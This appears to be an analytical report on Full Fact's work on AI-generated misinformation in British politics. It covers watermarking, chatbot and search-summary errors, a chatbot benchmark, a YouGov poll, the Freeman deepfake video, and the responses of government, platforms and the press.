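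Only 66 pieces of content in the dataset carried a visible or invisible watermark, or 28% if each fact check covered one piece. Some of the rest may have come from tools that add watermarks, because people can crop out a visible mark, and some may not have been AI-made. Still, a checker who relied on watermarks alone would miss most suspected fakes. Full Fact also looks at whether an account has shared AI content before, consults experts and asks the creator. Because so much depends on human judgement, it doubts that automatic deepfake detection can work at scale. Watermarks may become more useful, as Google announced in May 2026 that OpenAI, Nvidia and others would add SynthID to their systems.

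The 2026 report also contains much stronger examples of the liar's dividend, from Iran. In a guest essay for Full Fact, Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS described a verified photograph of a protester facing armed security forces in January 2026, which people linked to the regime dismissed as AI "slop". After a strike on a girls' school in Minab in February, Grok wrongly identified footage from outside the school as a 2021 bombing in Kabul. Opponents of the regime then called photographs of the mass burial AI-generated. In another case, people circulated fake "heatmaps", made to look like an AI detector's output, to discredit a photojournalist's genuine pictures.

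Alimardani argued that asking whether something is "AI or not" makes matters worse, because ordinary editing software now leaves traces of AI in authentic photographs. She wanted cameras, editing tools and platforms to preserve a record of any changes. Her cases come from a war and a country with severe restrictions on information, so they don't show that British voters would react the same way.

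### When AI supplies the answer

The 2024 report warned that chatbots make mistakes. For the later reports, Full Fact tested products that millions of people use without thinking of them as chatbots. In October 2024 it found that Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, was giving false answers on subjects such as MPs' expenses and the origins of the Northern Lights, and naming Full Fact as the source. Alexa had apparently taken the false claims from articles that debunked them. Amazon acknowledged the errors and seems to have stopped them.

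Google's AI Overviews, the generated text above ordinary search results, had similar problems. In August 2025 Full Fact used Google Lens, an image search tool, to search for screenshots from misleading videos it had recently checked. For at least ten clips, the Overview failed to identify the content as inauthentic or gave false information about it. Some repeated debunked claims from social media or failed to identify video game footage, and identical searches could produce contradictory answers.

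One video supposedly showed the car crash that killed the footballer Diogo Jota and his brother, but the footage was of a 2023 accident in the United States. Google's AI Overview described a black car wrapped round a tree, which the image didn't show. Google seemed to have matched the image to a Full Fact article about different content.

The 2026 report counted at least ten failures but did not say how many clips Full Fact had tried. Full Fact also chose videos that had already misled people, so the result does not measure the error rate for everyday searches. It is still a fair test of an important use, since people who are unsure about a viral video are likely to search for it. The charity also cited a BBC review in which nearly half of AI assistants' answers about news had at least one significant problem, most often with sources.

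To measure such errors systematically, Full Fact is developing a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. Since January 2026 it has put the same questions every day to leading models, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. They cover British elections, international events and general knowledge. By the time of the report, in June 2026, it had collected more than 11,000 responses to score on five dimensions:

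- Factuality: whether the claims are accurate and the model invents nothing.
- Transparency: whether it cites good sources, admits uncertainty and separates fact from opinion.
- Timeliness: whether the information is current and the model recognises when its knowledge may be out of date.
- Consistency: whether it gives materially the same answer on different days and to different wordings.
- Civic responsibility: whether answers on democratic questions are balanced, avoid amplifying misinformation and help people take part.

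Full Fact argued that existing benchmarks often come from AI companies or academics without fact-checking expertise, test a model only once and rarely include politically contested claims. Repeating the tests daily is an improvement because it can detect a model that gets worse after an update, which a user who asks a question only once cannot do.

In an early result included in the report, Full Fact counted over three weeks how many web addresses each model cited that it had not cited before for the same question. ChatGPT and Grok relied on a smaller set of sources than the Gemini models did. This measures consistency, not accuracy, since a model could cite the same bad page every day. Full Fact acknowledged that new sources are sometimes better, for example after an election result. The other dimensions require more judgement, especially civic responsibility. Full Fact also gives fact-checking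 sites as an example of reliable sources, so it could reward models for citing organisations like itself.

### The 2026 poll

YouGov surveyed 2,175 UK adults online for Full Fact (2026) on 29 and 30 March 2026 and weighted the results to represent the adult population. It asked, "Generally speaking, how concerned, if at all, are you about misinformation related to politics?" Eighty percent said they were very concerned (32%) or fairly concerned (48%). The question did not mention AI.

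YouGov then asked only those 80% "to what extent have your concerns about misinformation related to politics negatively affected" their feelings about five things in the past 12 months. The published percentages combine the answers "a great deal" and "a fair amount". To get a share of all adults, they have to be multiplied by 0.8:

| Feelings negatively affected | Share of concerned adults | Approximate share of all adults |
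|---|---|---|
| Trust in the accuracy of mainstream media | 57% | 46% |
| Trust in political institutions | 48% | 38% |
| Confidence that elections are fair and free | 42% | 34% |
| Willingness to discuss politics in person or offline | 35% | 28% |
| Likelihood of voting in future elections | 27% | 22% |

So about one adult in five, rather than more than one in four, reported an effect on their likelihood of voting. Among those who were concerned, 46% reported no effect. Full Fact presented the poll as revealing "how misinformation damages democracy", but the poll can't show that. The question named the cause and asked only about negative effects, so nobody could answer that concern had made them more determined to vote. People who distrust Parliament for other reasons may also have found misinformation an easy explanation. Respondents may have been thinking of politicians' own false claims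 as much as anything made with AI.

Two thirds of adults (66%) thought the government was doing too little about AI-generated misinformation, and 9% thought it was doing the right amount. Only 3% found it very easy to tell a genuine video from an AI-generated one, though that figure excludes anyone who chose a less confident answer. One in five (20%) trusted AI tools as a source of accurate information, compared with 9% who trusted political parties.

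In a poll reported by Full Fact, only 5% of respondents said they would be most likely to use an AI tool to check a political claim they were unsure about during an election campaign, while 49% would search online. The 5% figure probably understates the role of AI, because many of those who search will see an AI summary first. The poll can't be used to tell whether concern has grown since the Ipsos survey of December 2023, because that survey was mainly about expected effects on an election.

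### What Full Fact asked for in 2026

The 2026 report makes thirteen recommendations under four "pillars":

- Secure the information ecosystem: test how institutions and platforms would cope with elections and crises; require crisis plans from large platforms, search engines and AI systems; and make reliable information more prominent at times of high risk.
- Strengthen public resilience: teach media literacy across the curriculum, fund it for the long term, and give large online services a legal duty to support it.
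- Modernise laws and institutions: strengthen the Representation of the People Bill, the government's package of electoral reforms, with measures on political deepfakes and advertising; set up a national framework for information incidents; and create a statutory Information Resilience Unit to coordinate the response to them.
- Increase commercial transparency and accountability: impose duties to manage risks to society, set standards for labelling AI content, require AI companies to be open about their systems' answers, and give researchers and fact checkers better access to data.

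The fourth pillar contains the most detailed demands on AI companies. Full Fact wants providers of widely used systems, including Grok and Google's AI Overviews, to cite sources where they can, indicate when information is incomplete or contested, and explain how their systems produce answers, especially on health, politics and finance. Labels on AI content should survive when people share it between services, and independent detection tools should be able to read them. The charity wants these requirements in law, building on SynthID and the C2PA standard.

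The risk duties would apply to whole systems rather than single answers or images. The largest platforms and search engines would have to identify, assess and reduce the risks they pose to public debate, elections and public security, as EU law already requires. Equivalent duties would apply to widely used AI systems that the Online Safety Act doesn't cover. Ofcom said in 2025 that the Act doesn't cover chatbots that neither search websites or databases, nor let users interact with each other, nor generate pornography.

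In 2024 Full Fact treated AI mainly as a way to make false content. It wanted platforms to label that content and political parties to promise not to misuse AI. By 2026 it wanted AI companies regulated as suppliers of information in their own right. It had also largely given up on voluntary action. The 2026 report no longer asks parties for pledges, and nearly all its recommendations would require the government or Ofcom to act. It also omits the 2024 demand that platforms give fact checkers long-term funding.

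Full Fact's own tests suggest that citing sources openly would solve only part of the problem. Alexa gave a wrong answer and cited a source that had said the opposite. A citation helps only if the user opens it, and Full Fact reported that people click through from search results much less often now that they can read an AI summary. Warnings about uncertainty are also limited, because a system that mistakes one car crash for another may not register any uncertainty.

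## How government, technology companies and the press responded

Ministers have repeatedly agreed with Full Fact that misinformation threatens British democracy, but they have rejected most of the laws it wants. Parliament has given ministers new powers over chatbots and researchers' access to data, though it is unclear how far they will use these powers. A Commons committee and the Electoral Commission had raised the same problems, so Full Fact can't claim sole credit for either change. Technology companies have improved how they mark AI content, but Meta and Google have withdrawn some of their support for fact checking.

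### The Online Safety Act and AI law

The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee investigated misinformation after the 2024 riots and reported in July 2025. It concluded that the Online Safety Act could not keep the public safe because Parliament had not designed it to tackle misinformation. The committee thought even full enforcement would have made little difference, because the Act does not address the recommendation systems that spread lawful but harmful posts. This is very close to Full Fact's position, and the two were connected, since the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, wrote a comment piece for Full Fact's 2025 report. But the police inspectorate also questioned how effective the Act would be against fast-spreading disorder, as Full Fact noted.

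In its response that October, the government declined to legislate specifically on generative AI, saying the Act already covered AI-generated content. The Act does give platforms the same duties towards illegal AI images as towards illegal photographs, but most misinformation is legal, and Ofcom confirmed in 2025 that some chatbots fall outside the Act.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 then allowed ministers to extend the Online Safety Act to generative AI tools that it did not already cover. Full Fact objected that the extension concerns only illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI to commit certain offences. A chatbot that invents a manifesto promise generally breaks no law, so the extension would do little about the wrong answers that Full Fact has been testing for. Ministers would rather have flexible rules and work closely with the leading AI developers than pass a general AI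 law.

Ministers have also overstated what the existing Act does. In September 2025, one told Parliament that the Act's protections against illegal content included election offences, such as false statements about candidates. Full Fact pointed out that platforms have to take only the preventive steps in Ofcom's codes of practice. Election offences are not on the Act's list of priority offences, which trigger stronger duties, and Ofcom's guidance on judging illegal content doesn't cover them. Before the May 2026 elections, Ofcom told online services in writing that the Act does not explicitly identify misinformation as a harm they must address.

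This also limits what Ofcom's new Online Information Advisory Committee can achieve. It can advise Ofcom on misinformation, but Ofcom can't enforce duties that Parliament left out of the Act.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets the government require platforms to give independent researchers data to study online safety. Researchers will get no access until ministers write the regulations, and it is unclear whether "online safety" will include the effect of a ranking algorithm on an election. Ofcom has proposed three models: clarifying the existing law, placing new duties on platforms, or giving an intermediary legal powers to arrange access. Full Fact wants accredited fact checkers to qualify as well as academics. It also warned that rights to data in the European Union have often not led to useful access, so a British right could have the same problem.

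### Who would warn voters

Full Fact has asked since 2022 for published rules on who decides to warn voters about a threat to an election, and when. A minister, Baroness Taylor of Stevenage, replied in January 2025 that there were no plans for a Canadian-style protocol, "given the processes that are already in place". Her answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Elections* (2025), described the Joint Election Security and Preparedness Unit, which regularly brings together government departments, intelligence agencies, police and the Electoral Commission. When an election begins, the unit sets up an Election Cell to monitor problems, including information incidents.

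So officials would be watching, but the answer did not specify who would tell the public about an incident or how serious it would have to be before they did. In February 2026, two government departments would neither confirm nor deny that a protocol existed.

In its *Second reading briefing*, Full Fact asked for a law that names the responsible body, keeps it independent of the government of the day and sets the threshold for action. The government would publish the criteria before each general election and report to Parliament afterwards. Full Fact argued that this would protect officials as well as voters. If officials say nothing about an incident, critics may later accuse them of concealing it, and if they speak too early, critics may accuse them of interfering in the campaign.

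There is a reasonable security case for keeping some of this private, because a hostile state that knew the threshold could try to stay just below it. But Canada publishes its test, and the wording is too general to help an attacker much. Governments can publish the rules and still keep the intelligence behind a decision secret. A secret protocol, if Britain has one, can't reassure voters that ministers won't decide for themselves what to disclose.

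An official review has since supported part of the charity's case. Philip Rycroft, who reviewed foreign financial influence and interference in British politics for the government, reported in March 2026 that responsibilities for countering hostile interference online had "no apparent focal point". He recommended putting a permanent secretary, the most senior rank of official in a department, in charge of coordinating the response to threats to democracy. This change would not settle when the public is told about such threats.

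There has been more progress on crises outside elections. The police inspectorate found that police, government and online companies had not properly established how to work together during the 2024 riots. In 2025 Ofcom proposed that platforms maintain crisis protocols. The government's social cohesion strategy of March 2026 promised to consult civil society, experts and platforms during crises and to review the Online Safety Act's crisis powers. The review will consider giving trustworthy media more prominence.

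Ofcom's plans resemble what Full Fact has advocated since its 2021 framework, and the charity gave evidence to Ofcom. But Ofcom was partly responding to the riots, which probably influenced officials more than four years of lobbying did. An opinion article in PoliticsHome, a British political news site, presented the 2026 report's proposals and criticised Ofcom's plans for not going as far as systematic preparation.

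### The Freeman video and the elections Bill

In October 2025 a fake video on Facebook and X showed the Conservative MP George Freeman announcing that he was joining Reform UK. Full Fact concluded in *Video of George Freeman MP announcing defection to Reform UK is fake* that the clip was very likely AI-generated. Freeman told the Observer, in an article that the AI Incident Database reposted, that friends and colleagues had bombarded him with messages accusing him of betrayal before he knew the video existed.

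Freeman reported the fake defection video to the police. Norfolk Constabulary first recorded the case as a criminal investigation into a possible "false communications" offence under the Online Safety Act, then told him that the video was not a crime (White, 2025, *Norfolk Tory MP told fake video is not a crime*). The offence fits such a video badly because it requires the sender to intend psychological or physical harm to a likely audience, while a false defection mainly misleads voters and damages the politician's reputation.

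Other laws did not help either:

- The offence of making false statements about a candidate did not apply because the video appeared outside the regulated election period, as the Electoral Commission pointed out.
- The specific deepfake offences cover sexually explicit material.
- The foreign interference offence requires proof of a link to a foreign power.
- Freeman could have sued for defamation, but that is expensive and difficult when the people responsible are anonymous.

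The case came at a useful moment for campaigners. The government had proposed a code of conduct for campaigning but left it out of the Representation of the People Bill. PoliticsHome reported that around six MPs from different parties, including Freeman and Labour's Emily Darlington, were discussing amendments on deepfakes with a few peers. The Speaker of the Commons had also taken a close interest. Full Fact gave written and oral evidence on the Bill, but others were also trying to influence it, including MPs with an obvious interest in protecting themselves.

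Full Fact wanted seven additions to the Bill. Parliament's rules confine amendments to a bill's subject, which stopped several of Full Fact's proposals early. It told MPs that the Commons had rejected key amendments on online safety and media literacy under these rules.

| Full Fact's request | Response |
|---|---|
| Extend the Online Safety Act to threats to democracy | Amendments on regulating online services ruled out of scope |
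| Stronger rules on political deepfakes | None in the Bill as introduced; ministers rejected a ban in November 2026 |
| A public library of political adverts | Minister declined an amendment in April 2026 |
| Rules against misinformation in campaigns | Government omitted its own proposed code of conduct |
| A published protocol for election incidents | None in the Bill as introduced |
| Stronger investigative powers for the Electoral Commission | More power to share information, but none to demand it outside a formal investigation |
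| A duty on platforms to support media literacy | Amendments on media literacy ruled out of scope |

On the advert library, the minister argued that the government needed to avoid the unintended consequences seen abroad, where platforms had stopped carrying political adverts. Full Fact replied that doing nothing leaves powerful platforms to regulate themselves. The minister's concern is fair, since a library is useless if platforms carry no political adverts, and small parties might miss cheap online advertising more than large ones.

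The Bill completed its last two Commons stages on 2 September 2026 and went to the Lords the next day, according to UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026). Campaigners were still unhappy with it, as the title of Unlock Democracy's *Democracy campaigners warn of missed opportunities* (2026) shows.

Several peers called for a ban on political deepfakes when the Lords debated the Bill on 30 November. Baroness Hazarika, a Labour peer, cited the Freeman video and a fake in which Catherine Connolly appeared to withdraw from Ireland's 2025 presidential election, which she won. Ministers rejected a ban because there was no "reliable" way to tell whether AI had made something (Mortimer, 2026, *Ministers Reject Ban on AI Deepfakes of Politicians*).

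The objection has some force, because prosecutors would struggle to prove the use of AI if that were part of the offence. Full Fact doesn't rely on automatic detectors, and its checkers could not establish how the Starmer and Khan clips were made. But Parliament could instead ban people from knowingly publishing a realistic recording in which a politician appears to say something he never said, whatever tool they used. Freeman, for example, could testify that he had not defected. Police would still have to identify the person behind an anonymous account and prove what that person knew, and the law would need an exception for satire.

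The rejection does not rule out a narrower change. In March 2026 the government said it was considering whether electoral offences should explicitly cover deepfakes. Explicit coverage would give candidates clearer protection during a campaign, but it would have helped Freeman only if ministers had also extended the period in which the relevant offence applies.

### Meta, Google and the charge of bias

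In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end third-party fact checking in the United States and let users write Community Notes instead. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said that fact checkers had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they had created. Joel Kaplan, the company's head of global affairs, said that experts, like everyone else, have biases, and that these affected what they chose to check and how. He said that Meta then put intrusive labels on legitimate political speech and reduced the reach of that speech, so a programme meant to inform people too often became a tool to censor them.

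Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, rejected the charge of bias, saying that the charity checked claims from all political sides with equal rigour and that fact checkers also supported free speech. This answers only part of Kaplan's argument, because a checker can examine every claim rigorously and still choose claims unevenly, and Full Fact uses a lot of judgement in choosing them. Counting its checks by party wouldn't show whether it chooses fairly, because the parties may not make equal numbers of false claims.

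The censorship charge applies more directly to Meta, which decided what a rating would do to a post, although Full Fact joined on those terms. Community Notes do not give a small group of paid organisations that power, but users have biases too. Full Fact's proposal to involve independent fact checkers in the notes would restore some expertise, but Kaplan's objection would then partly apply again.

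In Britain, the free-speech argument has mostly been about the Online Safety Act. After age checks began in 2025, a petition to repeal the Act led to a Commons debate, but the government refused to repeal it. Full Fact wants Parliament to strengthen the Act. It says its proposals concern how systems rank and promote information, rather than what individuals may say.

Full Fact wants companies to give reliable information more prominence at times of high risk. Somebody would have to decide which sources are reliable, and moving some posts up a feed moves others down. Full Fact proposes public thresholds and accountability for how companies choose sources. These safeguards would make bad decisions easier to challenge, but a lawful post could still lose much of its audience.

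Full Fact also has a financial interest in this argument, and it told MPs about its funding from Meta and Google. Meta's announcement applied only to the United States, but a similar decision in Britain would cost the charity income, so it is partly defending its own budget when it calls for Meta to keep the programme elsewhere. That doesn't make the call wrong, but the best evidence for the programme would come from researchers whom Meta doesn't pay, using data that Meta has been reluctant to release.

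Google, which no longer funds Full Fact, decided in 2025 to remove fact-check snippets from search results. These short summaries showed a claim, who had made it and a fact checker's verdict. Google said it was simplifying the results page by removing features that people did not commonly use. Full Fact said the change would make it harder for users to make informed choices. If Google is right about usage, the immediate loss is small. The timing was still unfortunate, because Google's AI Overviews were by then giving some users claims that fact checkers had already debunked.

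The companies have done better at labelling. Google's SynthID watermark is planned to be used in other companies' systems, which is a step towards the common standards that Full Fact requested in 2024. It is hard to say how much Full Fact contributed, because Google and its partners also have commercial reasons to agree on a standard, and the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic content.

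The British government announced a taskforce on labelling AI content in March 2026, with an interim report due that autumn. In June the Bishop of Leicester asked ministers whether they were pressing other countries for common standards on provenance, the record of how media was made and altered. He said a deepfake from one country can inflame communities in another within hours (Church in Parliament, *Bishop of Leicester asks about combatting AI deepfakes*, 2026). This is a good argument against a purely British labelling scheme.

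British parties and campaigners have no legal duty to label AI-generated material, although the Electoral Commission has suggested labelling it clearly, particularly during elections. None of the main parties had made Full Fact's voluntary commitment on AI when the 2024 report came out, and the charity has since sought legislation.

### Press coverage

The Freeman video gave journalists a simple way to cover the subject. A local radio site reported the police decision, the Observer interviewed Freeman about his experience, and an opinion article in PoliticsHome used the case to argue for tighter laws. The article also called it unacceptable that Britain had no established plan for handling a major information incident, and cited Full Fact's framework and Canada's protocol.

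Some of the coverage contained errors. Mortimer wrote that Freeman had reported the video to the Metropolitan Police, whereas White's local report named Norfolk Constabulary. The headline on Mortimer's article also quoted ministers as saying there was no reliable way to tell "what's real", while the line beneath it referred only to telling whether AI had made something. The difference matters because a journalist can often disprove a fake by calling the person in it, without knowing how it was made.

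The most misleading use of the 2026 report was a headline claiming that only 3% of voters could tell real video from AI video. The 3% were the adults who told YouGov they found this *very easy*. YouGov did not test whether people could do it, and somebody who finds it fairly easy, or even difficult, may still get the answer right. When Which? tested people with real and fake videos, about 30% got them all right. The two exercises aren't directly comparable, but the gap shows that the 3% figure is a poor guide to people's ability.
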